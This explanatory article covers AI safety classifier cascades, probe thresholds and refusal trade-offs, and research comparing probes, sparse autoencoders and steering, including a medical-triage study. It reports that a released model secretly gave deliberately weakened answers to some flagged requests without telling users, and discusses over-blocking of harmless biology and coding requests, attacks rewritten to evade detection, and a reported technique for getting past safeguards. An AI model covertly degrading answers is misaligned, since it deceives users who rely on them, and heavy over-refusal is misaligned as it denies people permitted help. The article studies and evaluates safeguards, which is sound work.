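In the third design, the small classifier flags about 10% of traffic, nearly all of it presumably harmless. Refusing those exchanges would make the product close to unusable, so the small classifier passes them to the second classifier instead, and a false alarm uses only a little extra computing. The second classifier can't catch an attack that the first one misses, because it never sees the exchange. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks and accepted the false alarms.

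Suppose a million exchanges include 100 harmful ones. The first stage flags 99% of the harmful exchanges and 10% of the harmless ones. The second stage flags 95% of the harmful exchanges that reach it. If it ran on every exchange, it would wrongly flag 0.1% of the harmless ones. The 10% and 0.1% figures match the third design, in which the researchers calibrated the second stage to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The 99% and 95% figures are invented.

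| | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 99 | 99,990 | 0.1% |
| Both stages, independent errors | 94 | 100 | 48% |
| Both stages, fully overlapping false alarms | 94 | 1,000 | 8.6% |

If the two stages make independent errors, the first screens out nine tenths of the harmless exchanges that the second would wrongly flag. If the first stage wrongly flags all of those exchanges too, it passes them all on, and the cascade is no more precise than running the second classifier on every exchange, though it uses much less compute.

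In the real cascade, the two stages' errors seem closer to full overlap than to independence. The cascade refused 0.036% of real traffic, while the exchange classifier on its own, calibrated to the same 0.1% on WildChat, refused 0.038%. If the stages had made independent errors, adding the first should have cut wrongful refusals about tenfold. The comparison is rough, because the two designs used different underlying models and some of the refusals were probably correct. Still, one would expect overlapping errors from two classifiers trained in the same way to look for the same thing.

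A probe may add more independent evidence than a second fine-tuned classifier would. On about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming, the probe's scores agreed less with a fine-tuned classifier's than two fine-tuned classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The final design uses this by averaging the probe's and classifier's scores after escalation, with a weight of 55% on the probe. In tests on stored attacks, a probe and a small classifier combined in this way let fewer attacks through than either alone. That shows they miss different attacks, but not that they raise different false alarms. The probe on its own also flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

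Because a single flag ends a reply, the researchers also trained the probe to avoid brief false alarms. They averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not stop an answer, and used a training penalty that is largest for confident false alarms.

### How many refusals a missed attack is worth

Google uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report error rates on test sets, some of which include sampled user traffic, but not from live deployment. They chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted sum of its error rates. The false-positive rate on ordinary requests has a weight of 50, the miss rate 5, and the false-positive rate on harmless security questions 2. They first gave misses a weight of 1, but raised it to 5 because the probes missed too many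 attacks. The table shows the same probe design under both weightings.

| Error | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Short attack requests missed | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 39.4% | 26.3% |
| Attacks rewritten to evade detection missed | 69.6% | 42.5% |

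The weights apply to rates, and attacks are rare, so a missed attack counts for more than a false alarm even though the false-positive rate has the larger weight. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, then in a million requests a 1% false-positive rate means about 10,000 false alarms, while a 1% miss rate means one missed attack. Weighting the two rates 50 to 5 therefore treats one missed attack as being as bad as 1,000 false alarms. Under the earlier weights, it was as bad as 200. Measuring the probe can't settle which weights are right, because that depends on how much harm attacks and refusals do.

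Google's researchers also tested a cascade, but in theirs the probe can settle a case by itself. It clears requests with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends the uncertain ones, fewer than 10% of requests, to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide. No later stage checks the requests that the probe flags itself, so the probe needs the precision of a last stage when it flags them.

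### What happens after a flag

The probe in Anthropic's final design escalates about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system refuses 0.05%. If the probe refused every request it now escalates, refusals would rise about 110-fold. Its error rates would be the same in both roles, but a detector needs more precision when its flags lead directly to refusals.

Suppose stopping one harmful exchange does as much good as 1,000 wrongful refusals do harm. Under the threshold rule, a classifier that refuses requests then needs a precision above 0.1%. If it sent requests to a weaker model instead, and a wrongful switch did a fifth of the harm of a wrongful refusal, 0.02% would be enough. If it closed the user's account, and a wrongful closure did as much harm as 100 wrongful refusals, it would need about 9%.

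Anthropic used the milder action when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model. A low threshold was justified because misuse could be catastrophic and the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months, but the false alarms still caused enough problems to be worth fixing. In August, after rewriting the constitution and retraining the classifier, Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology-related switches to the weaker model in its tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still sent there.

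A change to a classifier can also affect harmless requests. Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the added danger was small. The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. More was at stake than the technique itself, because the US government had responded to the researchers' report with export controls and Anthropic had suspended the model for everyone.

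At launch, Fable 5 treated requests it flagged as related to cutting-edge AI development differently from other flagged requests, giving a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user, as Fortune (2026) reported amid a backlash from researchers and developers. Anthropic now says the Fable checks are meant to switch models visibly, although it blocks some requests outright, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning. A user who gets an open refusal can rephrase the question, complain or use another product, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may rely on it, and the developer is unlikely to hear about the false alarm.

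## Features that recognise a concept but do not control it: AxBench and later tests

The probe in Anthropic's final design only has to recognise dangerous exchanges, and the system around it refuses them. A probe is also a direction in the model's activations, but most experiments that used such directions for repairs have had poor results. Directions that recognise a concept almost perfectly often have little control over it. For example, a probe may detect that a model is about to invent a fact, but pushing the activations the opposite way may not stop it.

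A layer's activations for one token are a list of numbers (2,304 in Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B), and a direction is a list of the same length. To detect a concept, researchers multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. A high total means the concept is probably present. To steer the model, they add a multiple of the direction to the activations.

### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

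Anyone who trains a probe has to choose a concept first and collect labelled examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs neither. It is a small network that splits activations into thousands of features, only a few of them active at once. Its encoder turns the activations *x* into feature values *h*, and its decoder tries to rebuild the activations from those values:

h = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

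x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights *W* and offsets *b* to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term measures how badly the decoder has rebuilt the activations. The second adds up the feature values, so each active feature increases the loss, and a larger λ leaves fewer features active.

Training does not reveal what the features mean, so they are labelled afterwards. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to read passages on which a feature is active and write a description of the feature. The language model then predicts, from the description alone, which new passages will activate the feature. The share it gets right is the feature's interpretability score. This tests detection, since it does not involve changing the behaviour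 of the model being studied.

Each feature has two directions. The encoder direction is used to read the feature from the activations, so researchers use it to detect the concept. The decoder direction is what the feature contributes to the activations when it is active, so researchers add it to steer the model. Some researchers instead clamp the feature, which means they fix its value and use the decoder to compute the new activations.

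The best-known demonstration of steering a model with a feature is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's model with the feature for the San Francisco bridge turned up. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) point out that such examples are compelling but few researchers had systematically tested whether interpretable features control a model. They use the term "predict/control discrepancy", which they credit to Wattenberg and Viégas, for the finding that the features that predict a behaviour often differ from those that steer it. In their tests on ten simple topics, such as coffee and chess, SAEs and probes did worse than simpler methods, and steering often made the text less coherent than a plain instruction did.

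### What AxBench measured

Wu, Arora and colleagues published the largest comparison, *AXBENCH*, in January 2025. They took 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features for two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, and tested each method at two layers of each model.

To test detection, AxBench gave each method 144 training examples per concept, half of them containing the concept, and measured its AUROC on about 72 others. Some of the test examples were deliberately difficult, using a related word in a sense that had nothing to do with the concept.

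For steering, the model answered ten everyday instructions per concept while a method tried to work the concept into its replies. Another language model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the one that scored best on five of the instructions, and reported its score on the other five. The table shows averages over both models and both layers.

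| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter | not tested | 0.615 |

Difference-in-means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. It detects concepts as well as the probe does and steers more than twice as well. Prompting detects a concept by asking a language model whether the text contains it, and steers by putting an instruction to include the concept before the request.

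A reply with no zeros scores at least 1, so the probe's average steering score of 0.098 means that at least 90% of its replies scored zero on the concept, the instruction or the fluency. With prompting, at least 44% of replies had no zeros. Increasing the steering strength did not solve this, because every increase made the model follow its instructions less well.

The two SAE rows are the most direct test of whether better detection leads to better steering. When Wu and colleagues replaced each labelled feature with the one that best detected the concept in the training examples, the detection AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

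The detection task was fairly easy. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. Many of the concepts were topics with their own vocabulary, so a detector could score well without finding a direction the model uses. A harder task would separate the detectors more clearly.

AxBench also introduces ReFT-r1, a method that trains one direction for both detection and steering. It detects concepts about as well as a probe and has more than five times the probe's steering score. So a single direction can do both jobs reasonably well if it is trained for both, but training it only to detect a concept doesn't also make it good at steering.

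### Better labels and better-chosen features

SAE features might steer badly because their labels are poor. To test whether more interpretable SAEs steer better, Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three small models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, and ranked them by interpretability and by steering score. Kendall's rank coefficient between the two rankings was 0.298, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The coefficient was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs and near zero or slightly negative among the least sparse.

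Selecting features by their effect on the model helped more. Wang and colleagues turned up one feature at a time and measured how much this concentrated or spread out the model's next-token predictions. Keeping the features with large effects more than doubled the average steering score in all three models, for example from 0.142 to 0.289 in Gemma-2-9B. An SAE's interpretability had almost no relation to its gain from this selection (coefficient −0.07). They conclude that the link between interpretability and steering disappears for the most effective features. But they compared interpretability with the percentage gain, and an SAE that already steers well can gain little and still score higher than the others.

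In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) defend SAEs more directly. They labelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. A feature was labelled "baseball" if it was active in most posts with that tag and if most of the posts it was active in had that tag. They kept the 50 best matches from each site and clamped each feature at 20 strengths to find the most effective strength. With labels from several of the sites, the features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as fine-tuning had in AxBench, but prompting was still better.

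In AxBench's tests on Gemma-2-9B, SAE features averaged 0.166, fine-tuning 0.591 and prompting 1.074, so raising SAE features to the level of fine-tuning would close about 47% of their gap to prompting. That estimate is generous, because prompting also did better with the simpler labels. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested well-matched features for common topics, whereas AxBench took a broad sample. Their method did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

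Tuning the steering strength probably doesn't explain the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen describe AxBench as using one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues chose a strength for each concept. The choice of features seems to matter more, since the features that the new method picked steered better than random ones even with their old labels.

Some of the successful replies show that a good steering score does not guarantee a good repair. With the "alcohol" feature turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" as "bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly. That reply scored 1.5 out of 2, because AxBench rewards a method for getting the concept into the text. In a product, the advice would be an unwanted side effect. With the "China" feature turned up, the model answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing, which scored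 zero. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

### Why the best detector can point the wrong way

A small example shows how a direction can detect well and steer badly. Suppose a model has only two activations. The first is a signal *s*, which says whether the concept is present, plus 3 times some noise *n*. The second is the noise alone:

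first = s + 3n

second = n

The best detector is (1, −3), because the first activation minus 3 times the second leaves exactly *s*. The second activation contains nothing about the concept, but the detector gives it a large weight to cancel the noise. When the signal changes, only the first activation changes, so the signal lies along (1, 0). The cosine between the two directions is 1/√10, or about 0.32, so they are about 72 degrees apart.

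Suppose the model's later layers take the concept from the first activation. A push of length 1 along (1, 0) raises that activation by 1. A push of the same length along the detector raises it by only 0.32 and lowers the second activation by 0.95. If the second activation also controls how formal the text is, this push changes the formality about three times as much as the concept.

In 2014 Stefan Haufe and colleagues, working on brain imaging, gave a general formula for getting from the detector to the signal. The formula multiplies the detector by the covariance matrix, which records how the measurements vary together. If *s* and *n* are independent and each has a variance of 1, the matrix here has the rows (10, 3) and (3, 1). Multiplying it by (1, −3) gives (10 − 9, 3 − 3), or (1, 0). Brain researchers use this conversion because a decoder can put weight on a region with no relevant activity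 just to cancel noise, as *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026) apply the formula to language models in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. The formula gives the difference in means when applied to the detector that best separates two classes relative to the spread within each. That fits AxBench, where difference-in-means steered better than the probe.

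The algebra does not prove that the difference in means steers better. If the later layers subtracted the noise as the detector does, the detector would also steer well. Sadeghi and Becker therefore tested a series of directions, running from the best detector to the difference in means, for truthfulness and sentiment on three models with 8 to 12 billion weights. A strong enough push will change almost anything, so they compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

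The best detectors had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. For steering, the best direction was closer to the difference in means in all six combinations of model and concept, and in 59 of 60 when the researchers repeated the test at other layers. For truthfulness, the best detector moved the model's answers only 21% to 64% as far as the difference in means did. But for sentiment, the two steered about equally well, and a direction between them did better than either. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used the same kind of text for detection and steering.

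A detector can still be useful for choosing when to steer. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards answering "I don't know" to factual questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised such replies by 44 percentage points on errors where the model kept changing its answer, but by only 5 points on errors that it repeated consistently. It also replaced 7% of correct answers with "I don't know". When they steered only on questions that a probe had flagged, the loss of correct answers fell to 2%, and steering kept 65% of its effect on errors where the answer kept changing. In Gemma-3-12B, the probe made little difference because steering without it replaced less than 1% of correct answers.

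In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) describe adding a probe to activations as a "type mismatch", because a probe is a rule for scoring activations rather than a change to them. Similarly, a list of ten prices and a list of ten quantities are the same length, but adding them together makes no sense. They instead convert the activations into a description of the model's expected output, add the probe there and convert back. They prove that this changes the output as little as possible for a given change in the probe's score. If the concept can vary independently of everything else, the method also affects everything else as little as possible.

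In one test on Gemma-3-4B, researchers steered an unfinished sentence towards a third-person verb. The usual method gave probability to the unrelated word "to" along the way, while the new method moved probability directly from "maintain" to "maintains". The proof assumes that the probe is accurate and applies to the representations from which a model computes its output probabilities. It gives no guarantee for the middle layers, where most steering takes place.

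### Invented countries and JSON

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2-2B's tendency to make up answers about things that don't exist. For example, it often invents a capital for Norlandia, a fictional country. A probe separated 50 questions about invented things from 50 about real ones with an AUROC of 1.000 from the fifth layer onwards, yet the model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

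None of the detectors dependably stopped it. The difference in means between invented and real cases separated them perfectly, but adding it to the activations reduced refusals. An SAE feature was active for 88% of the invented cases and none of the real ones. Turning it up as much as 50-fold produced no extra refusals and spoiled two correct answers.

To find a direction that does produce refusals, they used the model's output weights, which convert an activation into a score for each possible next word. They averaged the weights for words that often open a refusal, such as "No" and "cannot", and subtracted the average for words that open an ordinary answer. They built a detection direction in the same way, contrasting cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" with confident ones. The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. Two random directions in a space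 this large would typically have a cosine of around 0.02, so the two are only slightly related. In three other models the cosine was between 0.13 and 0.20.

By contrast, one direction could both detect and repair a formatting fault. When asked for data in JSON, a standard format that other programs can read, the same model always wrapped it in the marks that set off a block of code. Galeone and colleagues subtracted the output weights for the opening code mark from those for the opening brace of clean JSON. The resulting direction told the two formats apart, and adding it removed the marks from every reply without causing any wrong answers. None of 100 random directions had any effect.

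Galeone and colleagues report that the angle between a detector and a steering direction doesn't work as a quick test of whether the detector will also steer. The two align almost perfectly in the JSON case because the same vector fills both roles. A detector they built independently, from the activations, was nearly perpendicular to the direction that fixed the formatting, as in the case of invented countries. More than one direction can also detect the same concept. Two detectors of invented entities both worked almost perfectly but had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other. And Llama-3.2-1B, with a cosine of 0.20, refused every question about an invented entity, while Gemma answered most of them.

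The two cases did differ in how well the direction that controls the behaviour could also detect it. The formatting direction had an AUROC of about 1, and the refusal direction about 0.7. However, a developer can run this test only with a direction that already works for steering.

Galeone and colleagues then turned the detection direction 15 degrees towards refusal and tried it on new questions. The model's refusals of questions about plausible-sounding invented things rose from 13% to 60%, and it wrongly refused only one of 55 questions about real things. This would be a useful repair, but the evidence that the rotation helped is weak, because the test compared the rotated direction only with no steering. In an earlier trial on 20 invented entities, the unrotated direction got 85% refusals and the rotated one 90%, a difference of one question. The unrotated direction already makes words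 like "Unfortunately" more likely, so it may have caused most of the increase in refusals.

Some faults may have no single direction that repairs them. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, looked for signs of correctness in models that write code by revising a whole draft several times. In one such model, DiffuCoder, a difference-in-means direction ranked working programs above broken ones with an AUROC of 0.842. Without steering, 43.3% of the programs passed their tests. Steering towards correctness lowered this to 38.8%, and steering away from it lowered it to 29.8%.

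The direction affected the code, but only made it worse. Miglani and colleagues suggest that "correct" is too general a target. One broken program needs a different loop condition and another needs a new algorithm, and steering along the same direction can't produce both fixes. Their direction was already a difference in means, so the geometry of noise doesn't explain this failure.

### Predicting side effects before steering

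Other properties of a feature give some warning of its side effects, though the angle may not. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tested 300 SAE features in each of four models by adding each feature's direction to the activations in a range of contexts. Duan recorded each feature's stability and collateral. Stability is how consistent the change in the model's output was across contexts. Collateral is how many other features changed at a later layer, relative to the size of the effect on the output.

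Duan then tried to predict these results without steering, using facts such as how close the feature's direction is to those of other features, how often it is active together with them, and how many output words it directly affects. Duan reasoned that steering along a direction close to those of many other features would also change those features. The predicted and actual numbers of disturbed features had rank correlations between 0.38 and 0.63, clearly higher than for predictions based only on how often or how strongly a feature is active.

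To test more practically whether the predictions help somebody choose which features to steer with, Duan ranked features that had not been used to fit the predictions, then steered in new contexts with those that looked cleanest and those that looked messiest. Each group had 25 to 32 features. An asterisk marks statistically significant differences.

| Model | Stability, clean and messy (higher is better) | Collateral, clean and messy (lower is better) |
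|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 and 0.538* | 3.49 and 4.01* |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 and 0.803* | 0.68 and 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 and 0.214 | 0.433 and 0.450* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 and 0.212 | 0.209 and 0.281* |

The features that looked clean did better on both measures only in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. Their side effects were about a quarter smaller in Llama, which would be a useful reduction, but only 4% smaller in Gemma. In both of these larger models, stability was low even for the features that looked clean, so the same push had rather different effects in different contexts.

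The most useful warning sign also varied between models. Crowding was the best predictor in GPT-2 small, while in Llama the number of disturbed features depended more on how strongly the feature affected output words. When Duan repeated the Llama test with an SAE four times as large, the predictions still beat the simple ones, but screening now helped with stability instead of collateral. A developer would therefore have to steer with a few hundred features to refit the predictions for each model and each SAE.

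The screening could still save time by suggesting which features to try. It can't replace a test of the steered model's answers, because Duan counted disturbed features, not worsened replies. A feature's activation may change without visibly affecting the text, and steering that disturbs only a few features may still put advice about drinking into a French lesson.

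## Correcting missed emergencies in medical triage

In *Interpretability without actionability* (March 2026), Sanjay Basu and colleagues counted how many wrong answers steering corrected and how many right answers it made wrong. They tested two small language models on medical triage, which means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. They gave the models 400 patient messages and case descriptions, and asked whether each contained a hazard and what to do about it. Three physicians had judged 144 of the cases hazardous and 256 harmless. The hazards ranged from overdoses and severe allergic reactions to lapsed prescriptions and privacy problems, so not all of them were emergencies.

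A program counted a hazard as caught if the answer contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose open model from Alibaba, caught 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and raised 40 false alarms. Yet a probe on Qwen's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. As with the invented countries that Galeone and colleagues studied, the model seemed to have the information but not use it.

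### What each method fixed and broke

The second model, Steerling-8B, passes its computation through 33,732 labelled concepts, and a user can set any concept's activation to a value from 0 to 1. For each case, Basu and colleagues overwrote the 20 concepts that differed most between caught and missed hazards of the same kind.

They tried three methods on Qwen. One clamped the 20 SAE features most associated with hazards. The other two, which they call activation patching and a truthfulness separator vector, are nearly the same. Both add the difference in means between caught and missed hazards at the last token of the prompt, one at layer 22 and the other at layer 23.

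| Model and change | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to a high but normal level | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: SAE features for hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: random SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
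| Qwen: patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

Concept steering did no better than changing random concepts, and much of the damage it appeared to do may be chance variation. Nearly all of Steerling's concept activations are already close to zero (99.92% are below 0.01), so setting 20 random ones to zero should change very little. Yet after this change, the model missed 29 of the 47 hazards it had caught before and caught 26 that it had missed. It had originally caught 36% of the hazards. If it had answered every case again with a 36% chance of catching each hazard, it would have lost about 30 catches and gained about 30. The researchers sampled the original answers from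 the model's predictions, so chance did affect them, but they report no second unsteered run to show how much the answers vary without steering. Steerling also barely distinguished hazards from harmless cases, raising an alarm on 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases.

It is also odd that clamping SAE features changed no answers, because it replaced a whole layer's activations with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction of them, which one would expect to alter at least a few. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated, but the change may also have been too small or may never have taken effect. In another triage study, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) removed three SAE features and also got no change, but they checked that the removal happened on every pass and measured its size. It averaged 0.4% of the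 size of the activations, too little to change an answer. Basu and colleagues report no such check.

Their SAE was also poor. They trained it on 62,662 tokens from the same 400 cases, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features. An average of 1,455 features were active at once, which is not very sparse. They say nobody had published an SAE for this model, but an earlier forum post, *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, reports training some, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAEs, hosts one with 131,072 features.

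The vector is the only method with a convincing effect. At strength 1, it fixed as many cases as it broke, as did patching and a random direction. Some of those changes may come from how the model generated its answers, because the researchers used the most probable next token when steering and sampled otherwise. At strength 10, the vector fixed 19 cases and broke 4, a split that would occur by chance about once in 400 tries. But the researchers computed the vector and chose the best of five strengths using the same 144 hazards they tested it on, so it would probably do less well on new cases. They ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at strength 10.

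### How many of the 3,695 features are false

Before steering with the SAE, Basu and colleagues tested all 16,384 features for a difference in activity between hazardous and harmless cases, and 3,695 passed. With so many tests, some features will pass by chance. If the cut-off were a p-value of 0.05, a feature unrelated to hazards would have a 5% chance of passing, so about 819 features would pass even if none were related to hazards.

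The researchers therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all the findings. It ranks the *m* features from the smallest p-value to the largest, and finds the last rank *k* at which

p(k) ≤ (k / m) × q

where *q* is the rate the researcher will tolerate, here 5%. Every feature up to that rank passes. With *k* = 3,695 and *m* = 16,384, the cut-off is a p-value of about 0.011. If none of the 16,384 features had any link to hazards, about 185 would still fall below the cut-off by luck, and 185 is 5% of 3,695. So the list has an expected precision of at least 95%.

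The list of 3,695 features is an excellent source of leads even if up to 185 of them are false, because checking 185 false leads at five minutes each would waste about 15 hours. It is much worse as a list of things to change, because a repair that clamped all 3,695 features would alter up to 185 unrelated ones in every conversation. Even 20 features picked at random from the list would have a 64% chance of including at least one false feature. The 20 that the researchers clamped had the strongest associations and are much less likely to be false, so false discoveries probably don't explain why the SAE steering failed.

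Even a true discovery in such a test is only an association, so more careful statistics would not have helped much. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) gives every feature a synthetic copy that has the same correlations with other features but no link to the label. A feature passes only if it predicts the label better than its copy by a wide margin, and the number of copies that beat their features by the same margin estimates how many false features passed. Of 512 features in a small model, 129 passed for sentiment at a 10% false discovery rate, which allows about 13 false ones. The test uses only activations and labels, so passing it doesn't show that turning a feature up would change the sentiment of the model's text.

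Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that in general no statistic of this kind can determine what an intervention will do. Two models can respond identically to every ordinary prompt but differently to a push in a direction that ordinary prompts never vary. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the feature that ranked first for association barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 35% to 40%.

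The gradient is a better guide. It measures how fast the output changes as the activations change, and computing it takes one extra pass through the model per prompt. When removing a feature had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer became more or less likely in 91% to 97% of cases. Predictions based on a probe were right in 17% to 35%, though Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. They still recommend association scores for finding candidate features. The gradient would have let Basu and colleagues estimate the effect of their 20 features before steering with them, although it becomes unreliable for large changes.

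### The missing figures for harmless cases

*Interpretability without actionability* doesn't report how steering affected the harmless cases. Before steering, Qwen correctly passed 216 of the 256. The vector pushes the model towards the state it is in when it catches a hazard, so it may also make the model recommend urgent care for a routine prescription refill.

Of the 200 real messages in the study, 12 contained a hazard. At the same rate, 1,000 messages would contain 60 hazards, and the vector would catch about 6 more of them, assuming it worked as well as it did in the study. Each percentage point it added to the false-alarm rate would produce about 9 more false alarms. A clinic might well accept that trade when some of the hazards are overdoses, but it can't decide without knowing how many percentage points the vector adds.

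Other experiments show how large the omitted harm can be. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) tested steering on sign errors in mathematics, using held-out cases and a plan fixed in advance. In one set of cases, steering fixed 17 of 41 answers that had a minus sign by mistake, but broke 70 of 93 that needed one. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) steered a small Qwen model to stop it abandoning right answers when a user challenged them. Steering made the model less likely to change its answers, whether they were right or wrong. The share of right answers it abandoned fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 13.8% to 1.5%, and its overall accuracy did not change.

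False alarms are already a problem in triage without any steering. In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) found that language models asked directly chose a more urgent level of care than necessary at rates of up to 50% on part of their test set. Their system has the model pick the relevant nursing guideline and work through its questions, without changing the model's activations. It lowered the false alarm rate to 2% or less while still missing few urgent cases.

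### Whether the probe had learned medicine

The hazards and the harmless cases in Basu and colleagues' test set came mostly from different sources. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards as vignettes, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Labelling every vignette hazardous and every real message harmless would take no medical knowledge, but it would be right on 80% of the cases, compared with 70% for Qwen's answers. This rule would have an AUROC of 0.83.

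Probes learn shortcuts like this. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) examined a sentiment probe and found that its most informative feature was about equally active on positive and negative texts, apparently because it detected the kind of text rather than the sentiment. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that some probes for lying seemed to track whether an answer was likely or followed instructions instead of whether it was true. In the triage study, the probe reached 0.96 at the first layer, where a model has done little beyond looking up the words, so most of its signal may come from vocabulary and style. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compared its probes with crude classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens, but Basu and colleagues made no such comparison in the triage study.

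The shortcut can't explain the whole result, though. The probe's AUROC of 0.982 means that when a hazard was paired with a harmless case, the probe ranked the two correctly about 98% of the time. In about a quarter of those pairs, both cases were written vignettes. Even if all the probe's errors fell among these, it would still have ranked 92% of them correctly. For pairs of real messages, which are what a clinic receives, the same calculation guarantees only about 70%.

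Fraile Navarro and colleagues avoided the problem by taking all 60 of their vignettes from one benchmark. Their probes detected emergencies in three models with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00, using activations from the case description. At the last token before the answer, the AUROC was lower in all three models and close to chance in Qwen3-8B. If the same happens in Qwen 2.5, the signal may have largely faded by the token where Basu and colleagues applied their vector.

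### How many hazards Qwen really missed

The 45% catch rate, the other half of the comparison, is too low. Qwen often wrote "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which the program didn't count because it searched for phrases such as "call your doctor". When Basu and colleagues used a looser search, the catch rate rose to 73%, or 105 of 144. That is 40 more catches without any change to the model, more than twice as many as the best steering added.

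They argue that the strict search affects steered and unsteered answers equally and so doesn't bias the comparison. But they also used the search to build the vector. If about half of the supposedly missed hazards differed from the caught ones only in wording, the vector may partly push the model towards speaking to the patient directly, and some of its 19 corrections may only be changes in wording.

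Tests of stronger models have the same measurement problem. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six frontier models on four emergency vignettes. The measured miss rate was 17% with the original multiple-choice format, 50% in free text, and 21% when the models had to choose a letter after a naturally worded message. Every free-text response scored as a miss was advice to get care the same day, which the scoring put in the category for care within 24 to 48 hours.

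The study also computed its headline gap of 53 percentage points by subtracting a catch rate from an AUROC, which is a different kind of measure. In terms of accuracy, the probe was right on 96% of cases and Qwen's answers on 70%, a gap of 26 points by the strict search.

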